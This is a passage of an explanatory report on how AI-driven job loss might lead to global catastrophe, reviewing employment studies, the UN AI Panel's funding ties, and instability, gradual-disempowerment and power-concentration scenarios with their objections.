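The UN Scientific Panel faces similar questions. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that its funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy financed by technology wealth. The Panel had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues cautioned that this was not evidence of capture.

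*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that an investigation by the British newspaper Byline Times had found close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems the Panel assesses. According to the newspaper, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Byline Times had made a similar charge against Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

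At least one financial link is public. Omidyar Network announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* put the purchase at $1.5 million, a tiny part of the company, though the shares would be worth far more now if the network kept them. Some Panel members have a more direct link to the industry. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft among the members.

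These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they don't explain why the Panel would exaggerate catastrophic risk. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach criticised safeguards, which an investor in AI would be unlikely to fund. Omidyar Network also helped found Humanity AI, so it funds work on the harms that critics say the Panel neglects. It has also given money to Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism. Tucker and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the Panel's emphasis mirrors the research interests of some of its most prominent members.

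The General Assembly made the problem worse by leaving the Panel's procedures vague. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have an assembly of member states that sets conflict-of-interest rules, whereas governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for the AI Panel. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish every member's interests and the size and conditions of each donation, and to set up a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. They also want it to explain how it ranks its subjects, so that readers can judge whether catastrophe got more space because of the evidence or because of who the Panel's members were.

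## How much has AI disrupted employment so far?

Job loss ranks high in most polls about AI and is the first step in the economic pathway, by which economic disruption might end in catastrophe. So far the evidence shows much less than mass unemployment. Total employment has held up in the United States and Denmark, where economists have some of the best data, but employers there seem to be hiring fewer people for office jobs that AI can partly do. In the United States, the decline is mainly among young workers. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

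### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could speed up or take over the work.

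Employment at these firms grew about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew about 4% even in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

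The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay barely changed. The gap was widest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which new graduates have, than know-how from practice, which they mostly lack.

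Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them began in jobs exposed to AI. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of the total.

AI may well not have caused the whole gap. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them:

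| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% |
| Working from home | 15% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9% |
| All three | 8%, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Adjusting for education makes a much larger difference. That adjustment hides part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, but it removes a rival explanation if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. Payroll records can't show which interpretation is right.

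Pandemic hiring explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. Relative to other occupations, exposed ones gained about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, leaving them well below where they started. When the same economists also controlled for each firm's overall hiring in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the decline became significant only in 2024. AI is therefore a poor explanation for the decline in 2023 but a better one for the decline since then.

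The 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In a large Census Bureau survey, it was only 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ most on education, health and public administration.

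### Denmark, where economists know who uses AI

An exposed employer may not use AI at all, so exposure is only a rough guide to AI's effects. Two Danish studies measure actual use.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and office work. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no effect on average earnings or hours through December 2024, even among people who used chatbots every day. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

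Young Danes, like young Americans, had lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't cut early-career jobs any more than other workplaces, which is evidence against AI as the cause, at least up to 2024.

Newer data from Denmark's central bank are less reassuring. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind trend than at firms that hadn't adopted AI. The effect came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but didn't lay off more. Wages didn't change. These smaller firms employ too few people to noticeably affect national employment, and AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries.

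The later data probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Firm size may explain more, since an average across all workplaces could hide a decline at small ones.

Comparing users with non-users can make AI look good for employment when users are taking business from non-users. For example, a translation agency that adopts AI might cut its prices and win customers from a rival that hasn't, which then lays off staff. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates two effects that such a comparison can mix together: higher productivity, which can lead a firm to hire more people of every kind, and changes in tasks, which help some workers and hurt others.

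### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest estimate of lost white-collar work comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that if white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, there would now be about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual figure of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

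About half of the shortfall is a drop in white-collar employment, which has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023. The rest is growth that didn't happen. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, which fits the payroll data. They are less certain about the cause and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

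I would put less weight on the 1.5 million estimate than on the payroll studies, because it depends so heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the shortfall would be just as large. The estimate also doesn't compare jobs exposed to AI with similar unexposed ones. It does show that something has changed in office work. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that output in the main white-collar sectors kept growing while employment fell. That could mean firms automated work, or just that they managed without people they hadn't needed.

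### Job postings and unemployment in 2026

Most of this research concerns chatbots, but AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, could replace more work. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses 34.8 million American job postings to study what happened after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. Firms more exposed to agents posted fewer jobs over the next six and nine months, mainly below senior level, but the wages they offered didn't fall. Postings are weaker evidence than payrolls, though, because employers sometimes advertise jobs they don't intend to fill.

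Unemployment figures show no similar change. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

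These results are compatible with the fall in entry-level hiring. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't capture the harm of lower pay and a worse start to a career. In the ADP data, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones.

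### Layoffs blamed on AI, and countries with little data

News reports of layoffs are a poor guide to how much AI has disrupted employment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, is a particular problem in the current wave of layoffs. A company that hired too many people in 2021 has a reason to say it is replacing them with AI, because that sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake. Payroll studies avoid this problem because they are based on job counts, not executives' explanations.

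The Panel also notes that most of the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. AI may affect fewer of their jobs directly. In Latin America, for example, exposure is highest among educated city dwellers with formal employment. A 2025 study by the International Labour Organization found that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that AI was more likely to change those jobs than eliminate them (Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*). Results from American payrolls may not apply to a call centre in Manila, where a foreign client could end hundreds of jobs by cancelling one contract.

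### Forecasts of productivity and unemployment

Forecasts differ much more than the studies do. In the lowest estimates the Panel reports, AI adds under 1% to total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Intermediate estimates put GDP 5% to 7% higher after a decade, and in one model of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages collapse.

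The Panel also cites a large survey in which the median economist expected US productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in the five years to 2030, or 1.9% to 2% if AI advances rapidly. The Panel's main text describes these figures as AI's contribution, but a footnote describes them as total productivity growth, in which case AI's contribution would be much smaller. The experts disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb the technology, and most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress.

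Productivity forecasts don't predict how many people will be out of work, because employers can use AI to produce more with the same staff. But they do limit how many job losses are plausible. If employers replaced a tenth of all workers without losing any output, output per worker would rise by 11%, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast gain of under 1% in a decade.

The Panel's chapter on the economy gives no forecast for unemployment, and individual predictions vary widely. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

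In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations, and that only about one in seven of them could switch with little or no retraining.

The speed of job losses matters as much as the total. If the 11 million lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each spent six months out of work, the US unemployment rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher. If they lost their jobs over two years, it would be about 1.6 points higher, roughly the increase in a mild recession.

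Current data can't rule out the faster version, because AI has improved more quickly than economists can collect and publish evidence. The Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown 11- to 64-fold since December 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. Firms also need time to retrain staff and reorganise work before a new technology changes how many people they employ, so small effects in 2024 are weak evidence about effects in 2028.

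### Jobs as a priority in their own right

Governments have good reason to act on entry-level hiring now, whether or not economic disruption could lead to a catastrophe. Most existing protections cover people who lose a job. Someone who can't find a first job gets no notice period or severance pay and, in the United States, usually no unemployment benefits, because eligibility depends on past work. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers warn that young people may also miss the experience they need for senior jobs.

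Much of the help for people struggling to find work doesn't depend on how much AI is to blame. Paid training places and hiring subsidies would help a graduate shut out by high interest rates as much as one shut out by AI. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, would rather use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services than rely on cash payments. A tax on automation would need much better evidence, because if AI isn't the main cause, the tax would slow a useful technology and bring back few jobs.

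The evidence justifies paying for faster statistics, including the data on AI use that the Panel wants developers to share, but not yet spending on the scale that mass unemployment would require. A rise in dismissals, or a gap among workers in their thirties and forties like the one among young workers, would be a strong reason to spend much more.

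## How could economic disruption lead to a global catastrophe?

The fall in entry-level hiring is far from a catastrophe. All three versions of the economic pathway start with a much larger loss of work than economists have measured so far, and each also requires several other things to go wrong. In the instability version, the loss of work would lead to unrest, extremist politics and conflict. In the lost-leverage version, governments and companies would stop serving people because they no longer need them. In the power-concentration version, a small group would use wealth and automated force to take control and keep it.

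None of these requires a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls that kind of danger "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or irreversible decline. With an "accumulative" existential risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

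### Instability

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. AI eliminates jobs in many occupations within a few years | People can't find comparable work in time, and benefits don't replace their income |
| 2. Protests grow and extremist parties gain votes | Voters blame someone, and mainstream parties have no convincing answer |
| 3. Extremists take power, or divided parliaments stop functioning | Courts, voters and other parties fail to contain them |
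| 4. Countries go to war, or neglect another danger such as a pandemic or unsafe AI | The trouble affects powerful countries, or several countries at once |
| 5. The harm becomes global | The war or other disaster spreads, and no one can stop it |

The best evidence concerns the link between economic trouble and extremist politics. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) compiled the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014. They compared how voting changed in the five years after the start of recessions with and without banking crises. After banking crises, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. The far left gained less. The result held when they controlled for economic conditions and differences between electoral systems.

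In *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), the same economists found that anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, violent riots doubled, and general strikes increased by at least a third between the five years before a crisis and the five years after. In crises since the Second World War, governments also lost support and parliaments split into more parties.

Two of their findings make this weaker evidence about AI. Most of the political effects had faded after a decade. More importantly, ordinary recessions had little or no political effect, and even severe slumps had much less effect if there was no banking crisis. AI could therefore cause heavy job losses without the same political reaction, unless it also caused a financial crisis, for instance because unemployed homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. These data also contain little precedent for mass unemployment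 while the economy is growing, which many people expect from AI.

But people could also react more strongly to AI than to a normal recession. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may see a banking crisis as the result of bad policy and favouritism, while they excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock. If profitable companies replaced their staff with AI, voters might well not excuse that either. The people affected could also be unusually good at organising. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be skilled and well paid, which may "invert the politics of automation". Nobody knows whether laid-off lawyers and programmers would turn to extremists or put pressure on mainstream parties.

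The Great Depression is the usual example of an economic crisis that ended in catastrophe. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke found that the vote for right-wing extremists across countries was affected by cumulative growth, not just growth at the time of the election. A long slump therefore helped extremists more than one bad year did. The effect was greatest in countries that had been democracies for only a short time, had lost the First World War, and had electoral systems that made it easy for small parties to enter parliament.

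Germany met all three conditions. The war its government started killed roughly 80 million people, or 3 to 4% of humanity. That is a global catastrophe by most definitions, though it is below the 10% threshold used in forecasting tournaments. The United States, Britain and Sweden also went through the Depression but remained democracies. These cases suggest that job losses would be less dangerous in a long-established democracy with few small parties, though extremists can also take over a large party from within.

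These studies provide good evidence that some economic crises help extremists and weaken governments. They don't show how often this leads to war, because they measure votes, parliamentary seats and protests. In the protest figures, a riot is a violent clash involving more than 100 people, which is far less severe than a global catastrophe.

The studies give more support to the idea that governments would neglect other dangers, since a government without a secure majority has trouble passing laws or keeping international agreements. Even a small effect of this kind could matter. In the hypothetical example used earlier to compare ranking frameworks, the pandemic had a 1% chance of killing 50 million people in a decade, and the job loss had a 50% chance. If the job loss led governments to cut disease monitoring and stop cooperating, and this raised the chance of the pandemic to 1.5%, it would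 add an expected 125,000 deaths, more than the 100,000 assigned to its direct economic cost.

In a thought experiment set in 2040, Kasirzadeh describes how several such problems could combine. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed to pay for a universal basic income. Manipulation and surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy at home to cooperate. In this scenario, unemployment makes society less able to cope with the cyberattack but doesn't cause it.

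### Lost leverage

The most detailed account of lost leverage comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, no AI system has to plot against people, and no society has to break down. People lose influence because AI becomes a better or cheaper alternative to them in almost every role. The argument has six claims, each of which needs something further to be true:

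1. Economies, governments and cultures now broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. The claim needs only rough success, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that these systems have also produced genocide.
2. People influence these systems through deliberate choices such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought. For AI to be a new kind of threat, this dependence must provide much of people's protection.
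3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. This requires AI to replace people in most roles, rather than just make them more productive.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will deliver those results more effectively. This requires the harmful incentives to stay in place.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse. This requires companies, governments and cultural movements to spread the damage faster than they correct it.
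6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure their own survival. This requires the losses to happen across many systems and to become too large to reverse.

The economic part of the argument rests on the fact that most customers get their money from jobs. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work about 60%. Growers, shipping companies and cafés work together to supply coffee because customers can pay for it. If AI did the work, people without other income would have less to spend, and companies would gain more from serving whoever owned the AI, or from supplying AI systems themselves.

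A company that wants people to check every decision its AI makes might have to give that up, because a rival that skips the checks can act faster and charge less. Students and employers would also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon make worthless. As fewer people learned those skills, companies would need AI even more.

Governments have depended on people for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. AI could weaken the financial incentive to educate people. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a student's education, which raises the student's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets $150,000 back. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, it gets back only $30,000 and loses money on education.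 Officials might still pay for it because they care about students or want their parents' votes, but they would no longer need educated workers to fund the state.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), compares reliance on income from AI with the "resource curse", in which some states with large oil or mineral revenues neglect their citizens because their wealth doesn't come from taxing people's work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have a similar incentive. They think the first signs would be freezes on entry-level hiring, followed by waves of layoffs that move up through companies.

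AI could make rulers less dependent on their citizens than oil does. An oil-rich ruler still needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. A government with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance might not need these people, and might be able to stop protests before they begin.

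Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture can spread harm as well as keep it in check. Governments regulate companies and public opinion influences governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to win favourable rules and make replacing human workers seem normal. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI might also find it harder to organise against it.

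Even a good remedy for unemployment can create this kind of problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But the government no longer depends on them for revenue, so they have less power to object if it cuts their payments or rights. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security now depends entirely on the state treating them well.

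People could lose influence without becoming poor. If the world economy grew a hundredfold while the part people controlled grew threefold, people would be three times richer but control only 3% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

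This argument is difficult to test because no society has ever been able to do without human work. History shows that governments and companies respond to incentives, and that states can become less accountable when their income doesn't depend on their citizens' work. It can't show how well laws, habits and moral beliefs would still protect people whose work had no economic value. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require every official to be selfish, but it does require competition to defeat most of those who try to keep people involved.

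### Power concentration

In the lost-leverage version, almost everyone, including company owners and political leaders, could lose influence to AI systems. In the power-concentration version, a few people keep control of the AI and use it to rule everyone else. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a version of this as a "tail risk" (an unlikely but extreme outcome) in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho also thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

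| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Income shifts from workers to the owners of machines | AI can do almost all tasks, and automation outpaces the growth of capital |
| 2. A small group receives most of that income | Few people own the machines, and neither taxes nor competition spreads the gains |
| 3. The group gains control of the government | Elections, courts and rival companies fail to stop it |
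| 4. The group replaces soldiers and police with AI | The AI is reliable and obeys the group |
| 5. The group stays in power indefinitely | No foreign rival, internal split or loss of control over the AI removes it |

Economists have studied the shift of income away from workers in most detail. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is the source of the full-automation model that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse. According to the Panel, labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero once AI does more than about 80% of tasks.

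Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks. People can do any of them, but machines can do only the simpler ones. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing too little of another. For example, an airline with plenty of aircraft but few pilots can't fly many more passengers by buying another aircraft.

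Suppose there are 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and a machine does an automated task as well as a person. When machines do 80 of the tasks, each of those tasks has 12.5 machines, while each of the other 20 has only 5 workers. Human work is the bottleneck, so an extra worker is very valuable and wages are high. When machines do 91 tasks, every task has about 11 machines or 11 workers, and human work is no longer the bottleneck. An extra worker then adds no more than an extra machine, so no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to rent a machine.

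This matches one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which has ten times as much capital as labour. Before the bottleneck disappears, output is:

Y = [Φ⁵/K⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵/L⁴]^(−1/4)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital (10) and L is labour (1). The exponents reflect the assumption that tasks are strong complements. After the bottleneck disappears, output is K + L, or 11. The table gives output and wages as multiples of their levels without automation.

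| Tasks done by machines | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 11.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100% | 11 machines and workers per task | None | 11 | 1 | 9% |

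Automation raises wages until machines do slightly more than 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85%, although output keeps growing until the bottleneck disappears. Policymakers could therefore see decades of rising wages and conclude that automation was safe, just before wages collapsed.

The labour share ends at 9% in this example, but it would keep falling towards zero if owners kept adding machines, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations of how the economy changes over time. If the number of machines grew by 18% a year, the long-run growth rate in one simulation, it would fall below 1% after about 14 years. The simulations also start closer to the present economy, with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. Their settings imply that wages after the collapse would be about 64% below the starting level.

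The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. In a simulation where machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly before collapsing. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. But if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising roughly in line with output, because investment in machines has time to keep pace with automation and there are always some tasks that only people can do. In another simulation, automation advances in a burst and then slows greatly. Wages collapse but start to recover after about nine years.

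A falling labour share therefore does not by itself show that workers are worse off. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also think further automation would raise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages rise until the last stages of automation. Falling wages alongside rapid growth in output would be a better warning sign than a falling labour share.

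Korinek and Suh's basic model treats the whole population as one household that owns both the labour and the machines, so it also doesn't show that wealth will concentrate. The household gets richer even when its wages collapse, but who benefits in practice depends on who owns the machines. In the fully automated example, the 100 workers and 1,000 machines each earn 1, for a total income of 1,100. If everyone owns ten machines, everyone receives 11. If ten people own all the machines, they receive 101 each and the other 90 receive 1 each.

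Ownership could become very unequal because a few companies already supply most of the chips, cloud computing and leading AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that even companies outside the AI industry have to pay these suppliers. If more of the economy came to run on AI, the suppliers could collect a share of the income from almost all economic activity.

Still, great wealth doesn't automatically give anyone control of a country. Governments can tax or arrest the rich and break up their companies. The danger is much greater if the same people also control automated weapons and surveillance. A group planning a coup today has to win over many officers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn the government. With a sufficiently capable and obedient AI system, the group might need only the few people who instruct it. A president or general who controlled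 such a system could also seize power without being rich, then take over the AI companies.

### Which endings would be permanent?

A catastrophe caused by instability would most likely be recoverable. Europe rebuilt after 1945, and most of the political effects that Funke and colleagues measured didn't last. The damage would be permanent only if a war or other disaster killed everyone or left survivors unable to rebuild, or if someone used the emergency to take power permanently. Kasirzadeh argues that past recoveries are less reassuring now because economies are so connected that a failure in one region can spread worldwide, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. These connections are a good reason to expect a crisis to spread faster, but they don't show that people couldn't rebuild.

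Lost leverage is more likely to be permanent, because people would have lost the means they normally use to recover. Strikes and tax boycotts achieve nothing if employers don't need workers and the government doesn't need their taxes. Early on, voters could still pass laws that kept people in important roles. By the end, they might still hold elections but have little influence over the government. This would be an existential catastrophe, though it lacks the final trigger and collapse that are part of Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk.

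Concentrated power could be temporary or permanent. A dictatorship in one country could be terrible for its people, but foreign rivals might defeat or outlast it, and its leaders might disagree about who should rule next. A worldwide regime with automated police and soldiers would be much harder to remove. Drago and Laine warn that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen". That would require the people in charge to keep control of their AI systems through every later advance in the technology and every change of leader.

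## What are the objections to the economic pathway?

Critics have raised seven main objections to the economic pathway, and none of them refutes all three versions. The objections are strongest against the instability version, in which unemployment leads to extremism and war. They also weaken the claim that everyone would lose influence once AI replaced human work, but they are much weaker against the claim that a few people could end up with nearly all the power.

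### Severe disruption is not permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who calls a depression or a war existential has to explain why people could never recover. Showing that they hadn't recovered after 20 or 50 years isn't enough, because they might still recover later. The explanation has to show why people would permanently lose everything that would normally let them rebuild or regain control, such as knowledge, working institutions or the ability to replace an AI system.

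They divide existential risk into two parts, which in simplified notation are:

existential risk = C × (1 − Q) + G

C is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance that people then avoid every permanent loss, and G is the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. The total chance of permanent loss is C × (1 − Q) + G. If C is 10%, Q is 95% and G is 1%, the first term is 0.5% and the total is 1.5%. The instability version belongs in the first term, so a critic need only show that people usually recover to argue that this risk is small. That argument does not lower G, which covers the lost-leverage version and any seizure of power without a wider disaster.

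But the lost-leverage version also has a gap. People often hand over decisions and keep the ability to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that ability could weaken, but they don't show that elections, courts and property would all stop working. The objection therefore defeats most forms of the instability version, while the other two versions remain plausible but incomplete.

### Would people let it happen?

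Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition. He argues that feedback in both accounts only makes things worse. For example, job losses weaken trust, and weaker trust makes it harder for governments to respond. But feedback can also work the other way, if layoffs make people angry enough to organise and win rules that slow the layoffs.

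He describes several ways this could happen:

- People act on what they believe, whether or not it's true. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and voters may likewise punish AI companies for layoffs that had other causes.
- Workers organise. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in their 2023 strike.
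- Countries differ. The EU's welfare systems and labour protections might absorb job losses that caused a crisis elsewhere, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI.
- Early decisions, such as whether companies release their models openly, can be hard to reverse and may send countries down different paths.
- Some people become attached to AI companions and defend the technology, while others feel that it limits their freedom and resist it.

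Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it.

He is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who accept that governments and public opinion can restrain companies. But he is right that they don't say when that restraint would be strong enough. The restraint makes a smooth, worldwide and unopposed loss of human influence less likely than their account suggests.

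Resistance can also fail. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the mills kept mechanising. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power and lock a society into its path permanently. He also expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. If he is right, this conflict makes the lost-leverage version less likely and the instability version more likely.

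Resistance is also most likely to work while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the public's ability to rebel is one of the main things keeping governments responsive, and that AI will steadily remove it. Jedlička's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a fight early on than to expect people to win it later.

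### Comparative advantage and bottlenecks

Many economists doubt that AI would put most people out of work. In a February 2026 essay, *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*, the writer David Oks makes two arguments. The first is that people and AI may produce more together than AI does alone. *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes his point that this could be true even if AI were better at every task. The second is that the slowest step in a process limits the speed of the whole, so a company that can write software instantly may still wait weeks for someone to approve it.

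A different argument, comparative advantage, applies even if AI can do everything people can. Econlib explains it with a master and an apprentice. The master is better at everything, including winding bobbins, but leaves the bobbins to the apprentice because the master's time is worth more on other work. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) uses the same principle to argue that people could keep good jobs alongside very capable AI.

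The principle of comparative advantage implies that people can find work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or carry out 20 inspections, while a person can produce 1 design or carry out 2 inspections. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 designs for each inspection, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in inspections, so people do the inspections.

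If an hour of AI time rents for $2, an AI inspection costs 10 cents, and no employer will pay a person more than that per inspection. A person who does 2 inspections an hour earns 20 cents an hour, or $2 for a ten-hour day. Producing designs would earn them only 2 cents an hour. If food and shelter cost $3 a day, this person can't afford to survive on full-time work.

| Rent for an hour of AI time | Price of an inspection | Person's hourly wage | Pay for a ten-hour day |
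|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $10 | $100 |
| $20 | $1 | $2 | $20 |
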